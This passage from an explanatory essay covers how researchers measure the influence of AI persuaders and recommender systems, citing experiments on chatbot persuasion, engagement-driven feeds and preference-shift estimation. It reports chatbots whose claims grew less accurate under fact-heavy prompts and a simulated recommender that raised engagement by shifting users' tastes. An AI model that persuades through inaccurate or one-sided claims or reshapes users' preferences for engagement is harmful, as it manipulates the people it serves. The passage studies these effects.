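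But Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add some evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. This would be a mental shortcut, and it could be a bias if most of the arguments add nothing new.

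A rational listener and a biased one can respond identically. Suppose someone starts at 50% and each independent claim raises the odds that a policy is good by 5%. By Bayes' rule, 12 claims bring them to 64% and 37 claims to 86%. If the 37 claims only restate 12 facts, a Bayesian who recognised this would stop at 64%, but someone with correlation neglect, who counts each claim separately, would still reach 86%. A researcher who records only the final opinion and the number of claims can't distinguish this biased listener from a Bayesian who has heard 37 separate facts.

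Speed may also matter because long, rapid replies leave people less time to think of objections, which could make them accept weak arguments. If this fully explained the AI's influence, Hackenburg and colleagues would have expected its effects to fade faster than those of human persuaders, because opinions formed with little thought tend not to last. When they contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The comparison gives no sign that the AI's influence was unusually shallow. It also means that most of the effect measured straight after a conversation is gone within a year.

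The evidence that facts drive persuasion is less clear for human persuaders. In 71% of human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more or less persuasive than the ones led by information. Persuaders may not describe their own methods accurately, since the number of claims they made did help predict who was persuasive. Still, the result suggests that people can be similarly persuasive using different methods.

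What persuades people to act may also differ from what changes their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information did less to produce political action. In their final experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

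The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, but participants also rated it higher than the fundraisers on six other kinds of influence, including stirring emotions and making people anticipate regret. The largest differences were in helping people plan how to give and in building up from small commitments to larger ones. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of being convinced, and they don't show which tactics the AI used. The experiment therefore shows a large effect on real donations but doesn't establish how the AI produced it.

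### What inaccurate claims do to the word "rational"

A false claim can persuade a rational person who has reason to believe it. In fact-checks of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 81% of the AI's claims were rated more accurate than not. The most persuasive prompt, which told the AI to supply facts, often lowered that share. With that prompt, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts, and in one experiment GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56%.

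The falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied.

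Whether it is rational to believe such claims depends on what the listener knows about the speaker. The customer in the earlier example thinks a $10 subscription is equally likely to be worth $4 or $12, and stays only if the chance of $12 reaches 75%. The company's chatbot makes two favourable claims. If the customer believes the chatbot is twice as likely to make each claim when the service is worth $12 as when it is worth $4, Bayes' rule raises the chance of $12 from 50% to 67% and then to 80%, and the customer stays. But if the chatbot makes the same claims to everyone whatever the service is worth, they are not evidence of its value, and a rational customer who knew this would cancel. An analyst will therefore record the full effect of the claims when using the customer's own beliefs about the chatbot, but no effect when using its true reliability.

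True claims raise a similar problem when a persuader selects them. A chatbot can list dozens of accurate points in favour of a policy and leave out every point against it. Someone who knows the list is one-sided should judge it by the strength of its best arguments rather than their number, but someone who takes it as a fair sample will be too easily convinced. Calling a chatbot's influence "factual" therefore means only that it works through claims people can check. The claims may still be false or one-sided, and people may give them the wrong weight.

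### Designs that can separate the two routes

The table lists what each kind of comparison can show. Several comparisons isolate the effect of an instruction to the chatbot or a limit on it, but that instruction or limit changes more than one thing about the conversation.

| Comparison | What differs between the groups | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative and neutral chatbots | Recommendation, claims and tactics | Total effect of the hidden goal |
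| Chatbot and information cards | Amount of information, conversation and tactics | Total effect of the chatbot over the cards |
| Same hidden goal, with and without extra tactics | Tactics, and perhaps accuracy and style | Whether asking for tactics adds influence |
| Factual and psychological prompts | Number of claims and style of argument | Which prompt persuades more |
| Normal and slowed AI | Speed, length and number of claims | Whether the volume of text matters, but not why |
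| AI summary and original review | Tone, and which facts remain | Total effect of the summary |

To better isolate a bias, an experimenter could fix the claims in advance and change only their presentation. One group might receive ten facts about a subscription presented as benefits they would keep, and another group the same facts presented as benefits they would lose. To study persuasion through facts, the experimenter could keep the style and length constant but weaken the evidence by replacing half the claims with repetitions or irrelevant statements. A rational listener would notice the loss of evidence, but someone who simply counts arguments would be just as convinced as before.

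Scripts like these give up some of the realism of a live conversation. Researchers could instead let the chatbot talk freely, ask people what they now believe about the service, and calculate what a rational person with those beliefs would choose. If 60% of customers stay but their stated beliefs justify staying for only 45%, the rational model leaves 15 percentage points unexplained. This method would probably understate the role of biases, because people who have just decided to stay may adjust their stated beliefs to fit the decision. Asking before they choose would reduce that problem, but the question might make them think harder than they otherwise would.

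## Recommender systems: what engagement data show and hide

A company that runs a recommender, the software that picks posts or videos for each user, relies mostly on records of what people do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of behaviour, including whether a user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Ranking posts by such predictions treats engagement as revealed preference, meaning a sign that the user wants to see the post.

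Suppose a subscriber to a streaming service plans to watch one episode, but each episode ends on a cliffhanger and the subscriber watches three. The service records three completed episodes. A system trained on these records will recommend more series of the same kind, even if the subscriber regrets watching the last two episodes.

Watch time captures the whole change in behaviour here, so it doesn't undercount the cliffhangers' influence the way a rational-agent model might. But when the company interprets the two extra episodes as value to the viewer, it mistakes an effect of the viewer's bias for an improvement in the service.

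### One user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a model that splits each user into two selves to show that this mistake can harm users even when a company cares only about their welfare. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking the impulsive self's habits into account.

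The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it wants to keep watching.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. At first the reflective self wants to be there, and gains v − W from each item. Once it has had enough, the user stays only as long as each item hooks the impulsive self, and every extra item costs W in lost time. Adding the two phases gives

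average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The user stays away if the net benefit would be negative. Suppose each video lasts a minute, with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The table shows what happens as the company makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Net benefit to the reflective self |
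|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because a visit would cost the user 4 | 0 |

From the first row to the third, sessions grow by 40% while the user's benefit falls by 80%. The company sees engagement rise steadily until p passes 5/6, when the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

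Longer sessions can also be good for users. If the company keeps p at 0 and makes its videos interesting for longer, so that q rises to 13/14, the average session again lasts 14 videos, but the benefit is 7 instead of 1. Someone who sees only session lengths can't tell which change the company has made, even in a randomised test. Some improvements don't change session length at all. Raising v from 1.5 to 2 with p at 0 doubles the benefit to 10, but users still watch 10 videos.

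Moreish content may also be more valuable. Suppose that value v rises with moreishness p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The benefit to users is then highest at p = 0.5, where they watch 11 videos and gain 6. Sessions are longest at a p of about 0.9, where users watch almost 19 videos but gain nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to users' benefit only up to a point.

A rational person would leave once they had had enough, which takes 10 videos on average whatever the value of p. A rational-agent model would therefore show no influence from the change in p. Whether the extra videos harm the user depends on a further judgement about which preferences count, and Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. If the impulsive self's enjoyment of an extra video counted for as much as a minute spent elsewhere, the extra videos would do the user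 no harm.

### Anchoring to displayed ratings

A company that asks users to rate what they watch, instead of relying on watch time, may still get biased ratings, because many sites display a predicted rating beforehand that can act as an anchor. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues studied how these predictions affect people's preferences at the time of consumption. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*, reports three laboratory experiments, two of them on television programmes.

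Participants in the television experiments gave their opinions immediately after watching. A predicted rating is useful evidence about a programme's quality before someone watches it. Afterwards they know how much they enjoyed it, so a rational person has much less reason to let the prediction affect their rating. They might still use the prediction as a guide to what four stars means on that site, or it might have raised their expectations and changed how much they enjoyed the programme.

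In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compared ways of displaying predictions. Graphical displays biased people's later ratings less than numbers did, but no design removed the bias. Part of the bias came from "scale compatibility", which means that the prediction and the user's rating share a scale. This suggests that predictions influence how people report their enjoyment, not just the enjoyment itself.

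A recommender that learns from these ratings is partly learning from its own predictions. Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars without seeing a prediction, the site predicts 4, and viewers move their ratings 30% of the way towards the prediction. The viewer gives it 3.3 stars. When the company checks its accuracy, it finds an error of 0.7 stars, although the true error is 1. The system also overestimates how much the viewer likes this kind of programme.

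More data may not correct the mistake. If the site always displays one star more than the average rating, ratings will settle at about 3.4 stars and predictions at 4.4. A million more ratings would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure. Ratings collected without a displayed prediction would reveal the problem.

### Phone use and self-control

An experiment with about 2,000 American adults provides evidence that real people have something like two selves. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They randomly assigned two treatments independently of each other.

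In one treatment, people received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the next three. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

The other treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override the limit. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. The treatment reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

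Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day in the long run, a reduction of 31%. This is larger than the 22-minute reduction in the experiment because using an app less today weakens the habit, which reduces use tomorrow. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, the researchers round the 31% to about one third.

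The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to cost. The participants also chose to join a study of phone use early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched their ideal screen time. Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population more closely increased the estimated effect of self-control problems.

The experiment changed people's limits and incentives but not their feeds, so the 31% figure doesn't measure the influence of recommenders. People might have trouble putting down a phone even if it had no recommender on it. The figure does suggest that a company would be wrong to count every minute of use as time users would have chosen in advance.

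### When heavy use is rational

Many people knowingly choose to spend an hour on entertainment after work, and a record of that hour is good evidence of what they want. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. These users may spend more time on social media because the algorithm suits them, but heavy use could also have shaped their preference.

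Even a strong habit can be rational. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of rational addiction, in which using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and the person takes this into account when deciding how much to use. Such a person would also have kept using the apps less after the payments ended. The lasting drop in use is therefore consistent with both rational addiction and a self-control problem, but other observations in the experiment can distinguish them.

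| Observation | Prediction of rational addiction | What Allcott and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the three weeks before the payments, which people knew were coming | Falls, because a weaker habit makes the later cut easier | At most a modest fall, 12% of the predicted size |
| Willingness to pay for time limits | None, because people already use the apps as much as they think best | $4.20 on average for three weeks of access |
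| Forecasts of one's own use | Correct on average | About 6 minutes a day too low, or 4% |

The demand for limits is the best evidence of a self-control problem, because people who expect to choose well have no reason to restrict their own options. Some participants may have set limits out of curiosity or to please the researchers, but those motives would probably have faded over 12 weeks. The small response before the payments indicates a different bias. Participants correctly predicted that the payments would have lasting effects, so they understood that their use was habit-forming, but they largely ignored this when deciding how much to use the apps. Their forecasting error was small, which implies that they were mostly aware of their self-control problems.

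These results are averages, so many individuals may still have acted rationally. The 22% who set no binding limits may have been using their phones as much as they wanted to.

Two other field experiments show why a change in engagement needs interpretation. Market Business News' *Hiding most Facebook ads increased users’ time on the platform* reports on a browser-extension study of 1,810 people. In one condition, the extension hid 82% of the advertisements participants would have seen, and those participants spent 6% more time on Facebook. A rational model predicts this, because advertisements make the site less appealing to use, and here the extra time probably reflects a better experience.

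Stalinski's *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* reports that hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks reduced the time people spent there. An analyst who relied on revealed preference would conclude that the toxic posts had made the sites better. A separate survey experiment found that toxic content makes people curious. People may find that satisfying their curiosity was worth the time, or they may wish they hadn't clicked, and records of time spent don't distinguish between these reactions.

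### Comparing engagement with what users ask for

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with users' stated wishes. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

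Twitter's randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. A revealed-preference measure would therefore rank the algorithm higher. But users rated the tweets it selected only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political selections 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets selected by the algorithm also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24).

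The gap between time spent and stated wishes is consistent with a system that exploits automatic reactions, but it doesn't measure bias alone, because people may give answers that match how they would like to see themselves. Stated preferences can also favour one's own side. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly changed. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with a larger pool might get different results.

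A more recent study suggests how an algorithm can end up recommending what people dislike. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues compared the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the personal values those users reported. According to NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*, the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with users' values. People generally liked and reposted content that matched their values, but they often replied to posts to argue.

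A system that counts replies as interest will show users more posts to argue with. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that replies made up less than 7% of interactions but carried much more weight than likes. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of an angry reply scores 0.02 + 0.4 = 0.42, so it ranks higher.

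X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said in August 2026 that angry replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in people's feeds. He said the company had since greatly reduced the problem by giving much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. For people who enjoy arguing, though, a reply may be a fair sign of interest.

### Estimating how a recommender changes preferences

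So far, the user's tastes have stayed fixed while the company misread them. A recommender can also change those tastes, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate such changes before a company deploys a new system:

1. Describe each item by a list of numbers x and the user's tastes at time t by a list u_t. The value of the item to the user is the product u_t · x.
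2. Assume that the user chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with u_t · x as the utility and an adjustment for how often each item appears in the recommendations.
3. Train a neural network on past recommendations and choices. The network estimates a user's current tastes from their history, and training adjusts it until those tastes, put through the formula in step 2, predict what the user chose.
4. Simulate how the user's choices and tastes would develop under the new recommender.

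The designer then compares the simulated tastes with a baseline, which is either the user's initial tastes or their tastes after natural shifts. The method approximates natural shifts by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. To make the comparison, the designer estimates how much the user would have valued the recommended items with the baseline tastes instead of the new ones.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. A recommender that learned to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes users ended up with, but −0.08 by their initial tastes and −1.09 by their natural tastes, the ones they would otherwise have had. It achieved its high engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. A recommender with a penalty for such shifts scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 on the same three measures. It produced about 30% less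 engagement but satisfied users' natural tastes far better.

Because step 2 relies on the Boltzmann model, the method can record a bias only as a taste. Suppose a viewer likes gossip and documentaries equally, and β is 1. With plain thumbnails, the viewer picks gossip half the time. A new recommender gives the gossip videos misleadingly exciting thumbnails, and the viewer picks gossip 73% of the time, even after learning that the thumbnails reveal nothing about the videos. In the formula, this can appear only as a change in taste of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, in favour of gossip.

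In this case the method overestimates the change in preferences, but it still gives the designer a warning. If the random recommender uses the same thumbnails, the viewer picks gossip 73% of the time under both systems. The estimated shift is then zero, even though the thumbnails still change what the viewer watches, because their influence is now part of the baseline.

Carroll and colleagues argue that some such assumption is almost unavoidable, because nobody can observe tastes directly. They also tested their method with a wrong formula for how users choose. Its estimates remained fairly accurate, but it predicted users' choices less well. A designer could treat those worse predictions as a warning. The thumbnail example would give no such warning, because a change in taste would predict the 73% accurately.

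### Later methods and experiments

Some later methods use evidence from outside the session to infer people's considered preferences. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a "System 2" recommender, described by Milli and colleagues, that uses the timing of people's return visits to judge whether recommendations serve their deeper preferences. This fits the two-selves model, in which the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But habits also bring people back, so they may return because of past use as well as present value.

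Other researchers have measured changes in real users by asking about their opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador*, 4,965 users completed the experiment.

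Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. For instance, they became more likely to prioritize inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists and that many kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, which likely explains the difference.

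This makes the chronological feed a poor baseline for people who have already used the algorithm, as 76% of the participants had. An experiment that only switched the algorithm off would have found little influence on political attitudes, as an earlier study of Meta's platforms did. It would have undercounted the influence whether or not it assumed that people are rational. The change in opinions could also have occurred without a bias, because the algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news media, and a rational person who didn't fully allow for that selection could have changed their mind too.

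Attitudes may also change when engagement doesn't. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five new ways of ranking posts with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Four aimed to reduce political polarisation and the fifth to improve knowledge of the news. The study presents its approach as reducing polarisation without lowering engagement. A company that monitored only engagement would miss such an effect, whether the new ranking worked by supplying better information or by removing posts that provoke automatic reactions.

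## Measuring influence without assuming a rational person

Gauthier and colleagues measured the influence of X's algorithm by randomly assigning feeds to users and then asking for their opinions. This method works regardless of how well the users reason. The table compares it with three other methods that don't use the rational-agent model.

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
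|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | Two groups of real people and a baseline | Any change in average behaviour, including changes that work through biases | Why people changed, and whether the change harmed them |
| Behavioural model | Choices under several conditions, and a list of possible biases | How much each listed bias contributes | Biases the analyst left off the list |
| Informed endorsement | A second answer from the same people, with full information and time to think | Choices that people would take back | Influence that also changes the second answer |
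| Simulated people | A model that imitates human choices | Possible effects of tactics nobody has tried on real people | Biases the simulation lacks |

### Counting the change in behaviour

A randomised comparison can measure influence without β, λ or any theory of how customers decide. Suppose the subscription company shows each cancellation screen to 1,000 customers, and 270 stay after the neutral wording and 400 after the loss wording. The loss wording's influence is then 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Detecting a smaller effect requires many more customers. The average effect of the government nudges in DellaVigna and Linos's data was a rise of 1.4 points, and the company would need about 16,000 customers per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

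A chatbot that adapts to each customer has no fixed message to test, so a researcher has to test the whole system by randomly assigning half the customers to the chatbot and half to the neutral screen. Google DeepMind's evaluation compared chatbots with information cards in much the same way. The result includes the effect of every tactic the chatbot used, even those nobody has identified.

The comparison doesn't separate a good argument from a trick, and it can make useful information look unimportant. Suppose half the customers get $12 of benefit and half get $4, but none of them knows which. With β at 0.2, 40% of each group stays after the neutral wording. An accurate report of their viewing hours raises this share to 60% in the $12 group and lowers it to 23% in the $4 group. The two changes nearly cancel out, so the average rises by only 1.4 points. The loss wording, with λ at 2, raises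 the share to 77% in both groups, an increase of 37 points.

The analyst can see the difference by splitting the results according to customer benefit. The report moves customers towards the choice that suits them, while the loss wording moves everyone towards the choice that suits the company. But the analyst needs a separate source of information about each customer's benefit. A true but one-sided argument, such as a list of next month's new series, could also push both groups the same way.

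The choice of baseline can hide influence. If the company has used the loss wording for years and compares a new chatbot with "current practice", a chatbot that also keeps 40% of customers will appear to have no influence. The same chatbot has an influence of 13 points when compared with the neutral screen.

### Fitting a model that contains the bias

A behavioural model can help explain why people changed. The best-known example is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) explains that prospect theory extends expected utility theory by assuming that people value gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. An analyst who fits such a model to choices can estimate the strength of each bias separately from β.

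With β at 0.2, the 77% share on the loss screen shows only that keeping the service feels $6 better than cancelling, so

λ × benefit − $10 = $6.

Any combination in which λ times the benefit equals $16 fits this result. If the customer has no bias, the benefit is $16 and staying leaves them $6 better off. If λ is 2, the benefit is $8 and staying leaves them $2 worse off. A λ of 1.31 and a benefit of about $12 would also fit.

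Data from the neutral screen can determine λ if we assume that the wording doesn't affect customers' welfare. On that screen, 40% stay, which implies a benefit of $8 and therefore a λ of 2. Without that assumption, an analyst could claim that customers are unbiased on both screens, and that the service is worth $8 to someone who reads the neutral text but $16 to someone who has been thinking about losing it.

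Even with the assumption, the analyst can learn from the two screens only that the benefit counts for twice as much after the loss wording as after the neutral wording. The neutral screen could be the misleading one. Perhaps it lets customers forget half of what they use, and the service is worth $16 to them all along. The analyst must therefore also assume that the neutral screen shows customers' preferences without distortion. The wording moves 37% of customers under all these accounts, but whether it harms them depends on which account is right.

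More data can at least distinguish one bias from another. Suppose the loss wording adds a fixed $8 to the apparent value of staying, instead of doubling the benefit. Both models predict that 77% of customers with an $8 benefit will stay. For customers with a $4 benefit, the doubling model predicts 40% and the fixed-shift model predicts 60%, so an experiment with those customers could show which model is better.

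A behavioural model can also overestimate influence. Chapman and colleagues found that about half of American adults give losses less weight than equal gains. If half the customers have a λ of 2 and half have a λ of 0.7, the loss wording raises the share who stay from 40% to only 53%. An analyst who gave everyone a λ of 2 would predict a 37-point effect instead of the true 13. A single λ of about 1.33 would reproduce the total, but it would not show that the wording makes loss-tolerant customers 11 points less likely to stay.

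The model also has to include the right bias from the start, as does Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes

The ambiguity between the two screens is an example of a general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer has to infer both parts from behaviour alone.

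Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. This planner fits the behaviour equally well whether the person wants money, wants to lose money or wants nothing.

The table applies this result to a customer who cancels after the neutral wording and stays after the loss wording. All four accounts predict the same clicks.

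| What the customer wants | How the customer chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule: cancel on one screen, keep on the other |
| To cancel after neutral words and to keep after loss words | Always picks the best option |
| To keep after neutral words and to cancel after loss words | Always picks the worst option |
| To avoid paying $10 for $8 of benefit | Doubles the weight of the benefit after loss words |

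Collecting data from more screens doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and the problem remains even then.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Their argument against the razor has three steps:

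1. Every account must reproduce the behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward takes only a short instruction, so no account can be much shorter than a program that describes the behaviour directly.
2. The first three accounts in the table can be built from that behaviour with a few short instructions. They are therefore almost as short as any account can be.
3. An account that matches human judgement needs extra information, such as how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to include such details.

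Choosing the simplest account would therefore tend to favour an absurd one over a sensible one. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner makes the program barely longer.

The first two steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann support the third step with qualitative arguments and present it as a conjecture. But the basic result, that behaviour fits any reward, doesn't depend on the choice of language or on the conjecture.

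Randomised measures still work despite this result, because the customer's behaviour includes what they do on both screens, and the difference between the two is the same under all four accounts. But the result limits what an analyst can say about that difference. If a company shows people a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product, their purchases are consistent both with the advertisement changing their preferences and with it overriding preferences that stayed the same.

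### Assumptions that narrow the answer

People often agree in their judgements of one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. For the subscription, it is enough to assume that the wording doesn't change what the service is worth and that the neutral screen doesn't distort that value. Together, these two assumptions give a benefit of $8 and a loss of $2 from staying.

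The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach in 2009. In their framework, one option is clearly better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, however the choice is presented. If the presentation changes which one the person chooses, neither option counts as clearly better.

If we ignore random error, customers act as though the service is worth $8 after the neutral wording and $16 after the loss wording. At any price below $8 they keep it on both screens, so keeping it is better for them, and at any price above $16 they cancel on both, so cancelling is better. At the actual price of $10, they cancel after the neutral wording but keep the service after the loss wording, so keeping it could leave a customer anywhere from $2 worse off to $6 better off.

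An analyst can narrow that range by discarding choices made under poor conditions. If customers who saw the loss wording couldn't correctly say what they would lose, the analyst would have a reason to disregard their choices and rely on those made on the neutral screen. The analyst would be relying on evidence of what customers understood, not calling a choice a mistake just because they dislike it. If customers understood both screens, the analyst would need a different reason to discard either set of choices.

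### A test for biased updating

Some biases are easier to diagnose because Bayes' rule provides a standard for what people should believe. *Bias Detection via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how to test for underreaction to evidence by observing only what people do. It uses the same model as Pan and colleagues, in which a person moves a fraction α of the way from their prior to the Bayesian belief.

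The test uses a message that would leave a person undecided if their α equaled a chosen threshold. In the earlier example, customers start with a 25% belief in a high benefit and keep the service once that belief reaches 60%. To test whether α is above or below 0.7, the company sends a message that justifies a belief of 75%. A customer's α is at least 0.7 if they stay and at most 0.7 if they cancel.

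The company can't send this message every time, because its messages have to be accurate on average. It can send the message a third of the time, so each test takes three attempts on average. Chen and colleagues prove that no other scheme needs fewer. With binary search, the company could estimate α to within 0.01 in about six tests. The method can't measure an α below about 0.47, because no single message persuades such a customer.

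The test avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that the tester already knows the customer's prior and how much the customer values each outcome. Suppose the high benefit is worth $13 to a customer, not $14 as the tester believes. This customer stays only if their belief is at least about 67%. If their α is 0.8, the message raises their belief to only 65%, so they cancel, and the tester wrongly concludes that α is at most 0.7.

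The test also assumes that customers never choose at random and that their only bias is underreaction. It could help a researcher decide whether a rational model is likely to overcount a message's influence, but it wouldn't detect a response to the loss wording, which contains no evidence. The test is equally useful to a persuader. Pan and colleagues use it in the general version of their method to estimate α roughly, before the sender searches more cautiously for the most profitable message.

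### Asking people when they are informed and rested

Another approach is to compare a person's choice with what they endorse under better conditions. A few days after customers use the cancellation screens, a researcher could show them both wordings, their viewing hours and the yearly cost, give them time to think, and ask whether they want to keep the service. The table gives invented results for a case where the loss wording raises the share who stay from 40% to 77%.

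| Customers who stayed | Neutral wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Would make the same choice again | 25% | 29% |
| Would now cancel | 15% | 48% |
| Total | 40% | 77% |

Of the 37 points of influence, 33 come from choices that customers would take back. The other 4 come from choices they endorse, where the wording stopped people from cancelling a service they wanted to keep. A helpful message would have most of its influence in the first row, among the endorsed choices. This method can therefore distinguish arguments from tricks by their results, without identifying the bias involved.

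The second answer is also a choice, and how the researcher asks for it can influence it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. Customers may also defend their original decision to avoid looking foolish. If the system has changed what they want, as a recommender might over several months, they may sincerely endorse the result. Asking before people use the system would avoid this last problem, but people can't always predict what they will value after trying something new.

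### Who decides what counts as a bias

The choice data fit two different claims about the loss wording. The company has an interest in saying that it reminds customers of benefits they had overlooked, while a consumer group has reasons to say that it frightens them into paying for something they don't need.

Expert and popular opinion don't always settle such disputes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Another study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also tend to overlook their own biases, so a customer's confidence that the wording had no effect is weak evidence.

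Loss aversion is especially hard to classify as a preference or a mistake. If someone gives losses double weight because they will feel twice as bad about them, the extra weight reflects a preference. If the feeling disappears a day after they cancel a service, the extra weight looks more like a mistake. An analyst could check by asking former customers how much they miss the service.

Measuring harm against perfect rationality creates a different difficulty, because people make mistakes even on a neutral screen. Armstrong and Mindermann define a system as overriding a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, meaning they do much worse than they could have. If staying costs $2, the average regret is about $1.54 on the loss screen and 80 cents on the neutral screen, where 40% of customers stay by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge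 that their definition has "no natural zero or default".

By this standard, a trick that made every customer cancel would cause no regret, so a system designed to minimise regret could end up using it. They note that the definition doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. A researcher who cares about those would need to report the change in behaviour as well as the harm, and to choose the standard for harm before seeing the results. Otherwise it would be easy to pick a standard that favours a preferred conclusion.

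### Language models as simulated people

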